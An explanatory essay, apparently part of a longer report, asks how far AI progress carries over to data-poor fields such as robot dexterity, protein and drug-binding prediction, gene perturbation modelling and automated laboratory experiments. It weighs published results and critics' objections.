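Language and vision models have helped robots learn to recognise objects and follow instructions from less robot data, but the benefit for skilled movement is much less clear. In 2023, pretraining on web text and images roughly doubled a robot's success with unfamiliar objects and places without any extra robot data, but it taught the robot no new movements. Some robots have since learned new movements from an hour of practice or less, mostly because their developers had already trained them on huge datasets of people or other robots handling objects.

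Robotics is an unusually direct test of whether AI progress carries over to domains with little data. A language model that seems to learn a new task quickly may have been trained on similar examples from the web, but the web has no large record of motor commands, forces or touch. Omelette recipes, for example, don't record how hard the cook gripped the egg.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, which takes in both text and images. The figure is similar for text alone. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take almost 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night. The largest dataset that people had recorded by operating robots remotely covered about one year, so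 at that rate of collection robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, doesn't expect to wait that long. He gets his figure by assuming that robots need as much data as language models do, that an hour of one kind of data is worth an hour of the other, and that nobody speeds up the collection. The last assumption is clearly too pessimistic. If the total amount of robot data doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years, and 10,000 robots working around the clock would collect that much in ten. Transfer from language and vision models could prove the first assumption wrong.

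He doubts two popular shortcuts, simulation and YouTube videos. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but gripping and hammering a nail are hard to simulate accurately enough. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but it's very hard to recover exact finger movements from a flat picture.

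His own proposal is to use conventional engineering to get robots working in narrow jobs, then save the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting parcels. That is far more than the one-year dataset, but nearly all of it is about parcels.

### From words to movements

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that engineers have extended to produce motor commands. Google DeepMind's RT-2, which Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, introduced, works like this:

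1. Engineers start with a model that has learned from web images and text and can already answer questions about a photograph.
2. They write movements as numbers the model can output like words. Each RT-2 action consists of eight whole numbers. Three are for moving the hand, three for rotating it, one for the gripper and one for stopping. The engineers divide each range of movement into 256 steps. If the hand could move 10 centimetres either way, one step would be slightly less than a millimetre.
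3. People demonstrate tasks with the robot while a computer records the camera images and commands. RT-2's demonstrations came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months.
4. The engineers train the model to predict the demonstrator's action from the image and the instruction. They keep some web examples in the mixture so that the model doesn't forget what it knew.
5. In use, the model receives an image and produces an action, the robot moves, and the camera takes another picture. The largest RT-2 model repeats this one to three times a second.

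Training makes this quantity as large as possible, on average over the demonstrations:

log π(a | o, ℓ)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's action a, o is what the robot observes, and ℓ is the instruction. The formula doesn't reward success, so the model will copy clumsy demonstrations as faithfully as good ones unless someone removes the clumsy ones.

Newer models separate choosing what to do from working out how to move. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, first writes a small step such as "pick up the plate" and then predicts the movements for that step, as 50 commands a second for the arms, grippers, wheels and torso. Knowledge from the web can help the model choose the step even if it doesn't help with the grip.

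### What RT-2 got from the web

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model that learned from the same robot data but didn't start from a pretrained vision-language model.

| Success rate | RT-1 | RT-2 (largest version) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the robot data | 92% | 91% |
| New objects, backgrounds and places | 32% | 62% |
| Instructions that need outside knowledge | 17% | 60% |

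Web pretraining made a large difference on unfamiliar tasks but none on familiar ones. The last row includes instructions such as moving a banana to the sum of two plus one. The robot could already move a banana, and its model had learned arithmetic from web data.

RT-2 also had more than a thousand times as many parameters as RT-1, so its size could have explained its better results. Brohan and colleagues therefore trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch, and it succeeded in only 9% of the unfamiliar tests, compared with 42% for the same network with web pretraining. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because a network that large is hard to train on so little robot data, and the smaller RT-1 did much better than 9%. The rise from 32% to 62% is a fairer estimate.

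RT-2's movements came only from the robot data. It was poor at holding objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In a separate test, a smaller version controlled a robot that had practised pushing blocks. The robot moved to the right object but let a pen roll off the table, because pens don't move like blocks.

None of this shows how much robot data the pretraining saved. To measure that, Brohan and colleagues would have had to train RT-1 on more and more demonstrations until it matched RT-2. Hernandez and colleagues made this kind of comparison with networks learning Python.

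The gap between understanding and movement also affects how researchers report results for newer models. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that averages 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. For movement, the paper gives examples instead of success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably the model can control a robot.

### Can robots learn from other robots?

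O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (*Open X-Embodiment*, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, containing more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. They trained shared models on data from nine kinds of robot arm. The models controlled each arm with seven numbers, and the same numbers could produce quite different motions on different robots. The researchers did little to correct for this, but the models still benefited from the shared data.

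The gain was largest where data were scarce. On robots with small datasets, the shared version of RT-1 succeeded about 50% more often than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots. On robots with plenty of data, it did no better than a version of RT-1 trained only on that robot's data, but a larger shared model did better. Similarly, in language and code, earlier learning replaces the most data when there is little new data.

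*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer on housework. About 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, the web and descriptions of the steps in a task. The robots then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in three homes they had never seen, putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. Black and colleagues report consistent success, but they scored each attempt by the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

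They also varied the number of places in the household data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of examples the same. More places generally led to better results. With all 104, the robot did about as well in a set of mock rooms as a version that had trained in those rooms. Versions trained only on household robot data did much worse, even when some of that data came from the test rooms.

Leaving out data from other robots hurt performance considerably. Leaving out the web examples made no statistically significant difference to housework overall, though it made the robot significantly worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of object. Web data may still have helped with the housework, because ten trials per task can easily miss a moderate effect, and the version "without" web data had still started from a model pretrained on the web.

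The company ran these tests itself, and outsiders have had more mixed results with its models. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a public version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in their own laboratory. Without further training, it succeeded at simple tasks roughly 20 to 50% of the time. That is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but too unreliable for practical work.

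### An hour of practice, or one demonstration

Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that Gemini Robotics, which it built on its Gemini language model, could learn seven of eight short tasks to a success rate above 70% from at most 100 demonstrations each, which took an hour or less to record. The company also reported that the model's successor, Gemini Robotics 1.5, could carry out some tasks on one robot after practising them only on another.

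In 2026, the robotics company Generalist claimed that its GEN-1 model learns each task from about an hour of robot data.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (2025) | GEN-1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

If these figures are right, pretraining replaced a great deal of robot data. But Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch, rather than building on a language or vision model. It used half a million hours of recordings, mainly from devices that people wore on their hands while they worked. That is about 57 years of continuous activity, so Goldberg's gap is narrowing quickly if these recordings count as robot data. GEN-1 is evidence that robots can learn skills from recordings of people, but not that progress in chatbots produces skilled robots. Generalist also chose which tasks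 to show, and it acknowledges that others fell short of 99%.

Generalist's next model needs even less data. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the robot receives one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and tries the task immediately, without any change to the model's weights. Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and unzipping a pouch, it succeeded 59% of the time, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task. Humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* points out that the announcement included no independent validation.

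As with the ARC games, it's hard to tell whether the model learned quickly or was already well prepared. Half a million hours of people at work must include many jars and zips, and Generalist compares the brief training to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. A robot that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush could also scoop it up with a dustpan, which is better evidence of flexibility. Generalist found no similar use of a dustpan in its data, but outsiders can't search the data to check.

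The company also claims to have found scaling laws, meaning that its models improve predictably with more data and computing power. GEN-1.5's error in predicting the next movement kept falling during eight months of pretraining. This is encouraging, but a small prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete a task such as folding a shirt.

Physical Intelligence found a similar benefit from training on videos of people. In December 2025 it reported that adding them almost doubled its robots' performance in situations that appeared only in those videos. The benefit emerged only after the model had trained on varied robot data, so human video seems to supplement that data more than replace it.

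### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most humanoid robot companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that video doesn't capture touch, which skilled hand movements depend on. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes a woman who took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took four times as long.

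Brooks also points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after people had spent decades or centuries learning to record and transmit them. For example, engineers knew which parts of a sound a listener needs because telephone companies had worked out how to compress calls. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back. Brooks expects that it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys a humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity.

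The example of the numbed fingers can also support Brooks's opponents, because the woman still lit the match using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. Fingertip touch may therefore matter more for speed than for success. The π0.5 model also hangs up towels using only camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Brooks's historical argument is weaker for images than he suggests, because many newer vision models don't use the image-specific structure he considers essential.

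But companies have mostly demonstrated tasks that suit robots without a sense of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding a T-shirt requires only pinching and precision no finer than a centimetre. A company could try to refute Brooks by attempting Holson's harder tests, which include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

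Brooks's forecast is also limited to humanoids. A pair of arms bolted to a bench could fold boxes at a profit next year without proving him wrong. His own company sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so he has an interest in how humanoids compare with other robots. He thinks touch can be recorded, and praises a device from MIT that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove.

### LeCun on world models

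LeCun objects that a basic vision-language-action model goes straight from an image to a movement. He thinks an intelligent machine also needs a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to, so the machine can compare several plans before moving. He often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because years of watching the world have already taught them how objects behave.

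Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, by predicting missing parts of a scene in compressed form instead of pixel by pixel. It then learned from 62 hours of robot recordings how actions change a scene. To pick up a cup, it predicts the results of many sequences of movements and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80% at picking up and placing new objects in unfamiliar laboratories.

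V-JEPA 2 used only 62 hours of robot data, which supports LeCun's claim that video can replace such data. But it took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and moving a cup is much easier than the housework π0.5 did without an explicit world model. So far, models that don't plan this way have done more useful work.

Researchers are also combining the two approaches. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) describes mapping observations to actions as only part of acting in the world, and surveys models that predict both actions and their effects. *PhysBrain 1.5* starts from an ordinary vision-language model and also learns to predict future scenes. So even if robots need world models, developers may be able to add them to existing models.

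### What happened with self-driving cars

Driving should be one of the easier physical skills for a machine. A car has a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, while π0.5 has to control 18 or 19 movements at once. A car also doesn't have to handle objects, only avoid them. Companies have recorded enormous amounts of driving. Even so, Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009 and later became Waymo, didn't open a service without drivers to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix.

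This is difficult partly because the important events are rare. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles of driving. To be 95% confident that a car is no more dangerous than that, a company would have to drive it about 240 million miles without a single death. An ordinary hour of motorway driving also helps very little in training the car to handle rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

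Having more data also didn't put Tesla ahead of Waymo in offering driverless taxis. Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with its driving software by the time it launched a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, but it still put an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo had far fewer miles but used more sensors, detailed maps and, according to Goldberg, a combination of learning and conventional engineering.

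Waymo gave about 14 million rides in 2025 and began taking ordinary passengers on freeways that November. It operates in several American cities and is gradually adding more. People still help its cars remotely in unfamiliar situations. So self-driving works, but after more than 15 years of development it still hasn't spread to most roads.

Household and factory robots could advance faster than self-driving cars because their mistakes usually do less harm. A robot that drops one sock in twenty might still be worth having, so a company could sell it early and learn from its failures. This doesn't apply to a robot that lifts elderly patients out of bed. As with driving, the failures that matter most are too harmful to allow for the sake of collecting data.

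## Does progress carry over to experimental science?

AI progress has carried over to experimental science mainly where laboratories had already collected plenty of the right data. For example, AI now predicts the shapes of most proteins very well. Where few people have done the relevant experiments, large models have often done no better than simple arithmetic, as in predicting how a cell will respond when a scientist changes the activity of one of its genes.

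### The archive behind AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a narrow system, predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. It learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories deposit the positions of proteins' atoms in a standard format. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that about 100,000 unique proteins had known structures. They also report that determining a single structure can take months or years, so if each took six months, 100,000 structures would require 50,000 years of work.

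The field also had a clear way to score predictions. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes a contest called CASP, which since 1994 has given researchers the sequences of proteins whose structures other laboratories are still determining, then compared the predictions with the results. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

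A hundred thousand examples isn't many for a neural network, so the designers supplemented them with genetic sequences, which cost far less to obtain than structures. One database that AlphaFold searches contains 2.2 billion sequences. For each protein, AlphaFold lines up related sequences from other organisms and looks for positions that change together. Suppose that whenever the amino acid at position 20 switches from a positive to a negative charge, the one at position 85 switches the other way. The two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change to only one of them would have kept the protein from holding together.

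The designers also trained AlphaFold on its own predictions. An early version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and they trained a new network on a mixture of its most confident predictions and real structures, which improved accuracy considerably. They also built in some geometry, such as the rule that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network didn't need to learn it from examples.

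AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues tested this by removing two large databases that include genetic material from soil and seawater. Removing either one lowered average accuracy by less than a point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, and by more than 20 for a few proteins. AlphaFold is also weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins, and many proteins have parts with no fixed shape to record.

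*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had produced structures covering only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold then produced predictions for nearly all of them. So cheap sequence data can replace much of the expensive structural data, but this worked because evolution happens to leave traces of a protein's shape in its sequence. There may be no equivalent source of cheap data for predicting a drug's side effects, for example.

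### From proteins to drugs

Drug designers need to know how a small molecule sits inside a protein. AlphaFold 3 and several rivals predict the structure of the protein and the molecule together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule correctly in 80.5% of cases on a standard benchmark. But some test cases may have closely resembled the training data.

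Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four cofolding models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. The models were right more often when a case more closely resembled their training data. They usually found the right pocket in the protein, but struggled to place an unfamiliar molecule inside it. They did somewhat better with molecules that appear many times in the archive, which suggests that scarce data are part of the problem. However, training a newer model, Boltz-2, on more than 25,000 extra entries only made more of the cases familiar, and it was no better at the unfamiliar ones.

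Another test altered the pocket so that the molecule should no longer fit. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* found that the models often still placed the molecule in the same position, as if they were reproducing a memorized answer instead of calculating the forces.

Models like this can still be a good guide to what to test next, even if their predictions are imperfect, as long as someone does the tests. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new drug-like molecules that used protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and a separate program to fit molecules into them. These searches found about as many good candidates as searches that used structures from experiments.

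### Predicting how a cell will respond

Biologists can turn a gene up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. A model that predicted the results could make many of these experiments unnecessary. Several groups have therefore trained large networks on measurements from millions of cells, hoping the networks would learn how cells work the way language models learn from text.

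Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these pretrained models and two other deep learning models. In one dataset, scientists had activated 100 genes separately and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest serious competitor used only addition:

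effect of A and B together = A alone + B alone − untreated cells

If a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 7 when A is active and 6 when B is active, the formula predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 when both are active. The readings are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the effects. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this formula.

Addition is hard to beat on average because genes mostly don't interact. Only about 4% of the combinations that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined had an effect detectably different from the sum. Biologists would most like to predict these exceptions, but the models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change. No model consistently beat the average of the effects in the training data when predicting the effect of altering a gene that was never altered in that data.

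The data contain far fewer distinct examples than measurements, because a hundred cells with the same gene switched off are all measurements of one example. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, used two experiments that each measured over 170,000 cells but covered only 1,543 and 1,092 alterations. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, and the dataset above had 124 of them.

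A simple linear model did best after pretraining on data from altering genes in a different type of cell. Pretraining on collections of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit. A likely reason is that these collections show which genes tend to be active together but not why, so even millions of observations can't easily replace data from a few thousand gene alterations. If genes A and B rise and fall together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or something else may drive both. Switching off A would silence B only in the first case.

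Critics have objected to how such studies measure success. Suppose altering any gene stresses the cell, which changes the activity of the same 50 genes, and each alteration also changes the activity of one gene specific to it. A program that always predicts the stress reaction gets 50 of the 51 changes right, but is no help in choosing which gene to alter. *Systema* proposes discounting such shared changes, and in its own tests on ten datasets, simple averages performed about as well as established methods. According to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, the pretrained models do better on the measures used in several newer benchmarks, and the question is still unsettled.

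Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did try several measures, with the same overall result, and they asked the models' developers to check their code. But they used only four datasets, three of them from one line of leukaemia cells, and the developers of at least one model had deliberately left cancer cells out of its training. At Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple method beat the best deep models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will react to a known stimulus. The pretrained models may prove useful for particular purposes, but most tests so far have not supported the hope that they had learned a general picture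 of the cell.

### Learning from invented tables

Many laboratories have only a few hundred rows of data in a spreadsheet and no large model. Each row might be a patient or an alloy, and the task is to predict one column from the others. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced TabPFN, a model designed for such tables, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*.

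Its training data contain no real tables at all. A program invents a random network of causes and effects, generates a table from it, adds complications such as noise and missing values, and hides some of the answers. TabPFN practised filling in the hidden answers on about 100 million of these tables. A scientist then gives it a real table, including the rows whose answers are unknown, and it predicts those answers in a few seconds by in-context learning. In effect, TabPFN approximates

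P(answer | table) = Σ P(answer | process, table) × P(process | table)

where the sum runs over all the processes that could have produced an invented table. Processes that explain the known rows well count for more in the prediction.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 input columns. The strongest single competing method was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each dataset, the scores below run from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best.

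| | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting categories, standard settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Predicting categories, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting numbers, standard settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting numbers, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

This scale can make small differences look large, because the worst method gets 0 even if it is only slightly worse than the rest. A more useful result is that TabPFN with half of the rows did as well as CatBoost with all of them, so its assumptions helped about as much as doubling the data. That is valuable when each row is a patient, but it is far less than the several-hundredfold reduction in data needed when a network trained on ordinary text learns a little Python. TabPFN's assumptions cover what tables tend to be like and include no knowledge of patients or alloys.

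Hollmann and colleagues expect tree methods to do better on larger tables and on numbers that change abruptly. The advantage of tabular foundation models may also be smaller in medicine, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no clear gain over older methods.

TabPFN is a counterexample to Reed's claim that isolated AI researchers would need real problems to develop better learning algorithms. It learned entirely from synthetic problems, and it works on real ones. But people who knew what real tables look like designed those synthetic problems and checked the result on real data. Assumptions about tables also can't make up for a missing measurement, such as a gene that a disease depends on but nobody recorded.

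### Claude and the jumbo phages

General models contribute to science differently, by reading papers, writing software and looking for patterns in data that other people have collected. The best-known recent case is an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*.

The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples and asked it to search public databases for unusual ones. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, examined about 3,500 candidates and picked the 20 most promising. One copy noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme gene in jumbo phages, large viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR,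 the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's estimate that the search would take an expert weeks or months. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments showed that the virus's repeats produce a set of short RNAs. Anthropic doesn't know what the enzyme system does, and other scientists haven't yet reviewed the paper.

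The search may not have been as independent as Anthropic claimed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He told The New York Times that the group had found the repeats more than a year earlier (the article also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He said they hadn't published the repeats but had shared drafts and key findings with Claude while using it for other work. He suspects that Anthropic trained later models on this material, though he says he can't be sure. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

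If Mestre's suspicion is right, the case shows very little about whether AI can make discoveries. If Anthropic is right, Claude found in a day something that specialists had thought worth years of study, which is impressive even though the specialists found it first. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is true without examining how Claude was trained and what the agents did. Claude searched the literature to check that the pattern was new, but that search couldn't reveal what was in a laboratory's unpublished drafts.

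Even on Anthropic's account, this search had plenty of data to draw on. The databases hold billions of gene sequences, and Claude's evidence that the virus makes the RNAs came from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers recorded the RNA in infected bacteria. There is little information about what the system is for, and finding that out takes new experiments.

Choosing experiments well could still save a lot of time. If testing one candidate took a scientist a week, testing 3,500 would take 67 years, while testing 20 would take about five months. This saving is real only if the interesting candidates are among the 20, and nobody has tested a sample of the others to see whether Claude missed any.

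### A laboratory that runs itself

Automated laboratories can speed up the experiments themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to one. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than in the best earlier published work.

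This doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed, because anyone with robots that can test 36,000 mixtures might find a cheaper one. A proper comparison would give a rival the same experiments to choose from. Benjamin Shields, Abigail Doyle and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2021, with an ordinary statistical program instead of a language model. They measured the yield of a chemical reaction under all 1,728 combinations of certain ingredients, temperatures and concentrations. Fifty expert chemists and engineers then played the same game as the program, picking five combinations at a time and seeing the real yields.

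The experts' first choices were better, since the program began at random. But the program overtook their average within three rounds, and it always found a nearly perfect yield within the 100 experiments allowed, which many of the experts did not. A program can therefore choose the next experiment better than specialists. The conditions were favourable, though, because people had already decided which 1,728 combinations were worth considering, and a reaction's yield is a single number that a laboratory can measure quickly. A trial of a dementia drug has neither advantage, and robots can't shorten the wait while patients' brains age.

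### Why proofs are different

Mathematics has disputes about credit too. The New York Times article that The Irish Times republished also mentions a leading mathematician who had been using OpenAI's models to work on a long-standing puzzle before the company's researchers claimed to have solved it. Whoever deserves the credit, mathematicians can check the proof without collecting new data. If someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step.

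A low success rate is tolerable when answers can be checked quickly. Suppose a model produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, and a computer takes a minute to check each one. The model will typically have a proof within a day. Now suppose one in 1,000 of its biology hypotheses is also correct, but each takes a week to test. A single laboratory would need about 19 years to test 1,000 of them. Success in mathematics can come from the best of thousands of attempts, but a laboratory has time to test only the first few. A model that solves hard open problems may therefore still be bad at choosing which experiment to run.

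The other difference is that experimental science needs new information. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a mathematician who knows them already has all the information needed to prove it, however hard the proof is to find. Nobody can deduce from the medical literature whether a new drug damages the liver. If two explanations fit every existing result, a better reasoner may design a better experiment to distinguish them, but someone still has to run it.

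Skill in mathematics could help laboratories most by replacing experiments with calculations. In principle, the laws of physics determine how a protein folds, but Jumper and colleagues note that simulating this is too demanding for even moderate-sized proteins. An AI that found a much faster method of simulation would reduce the need for data in a class of problems. Biologists would still have to test the method's predictions against real proteins, as CASP has done since 1994.
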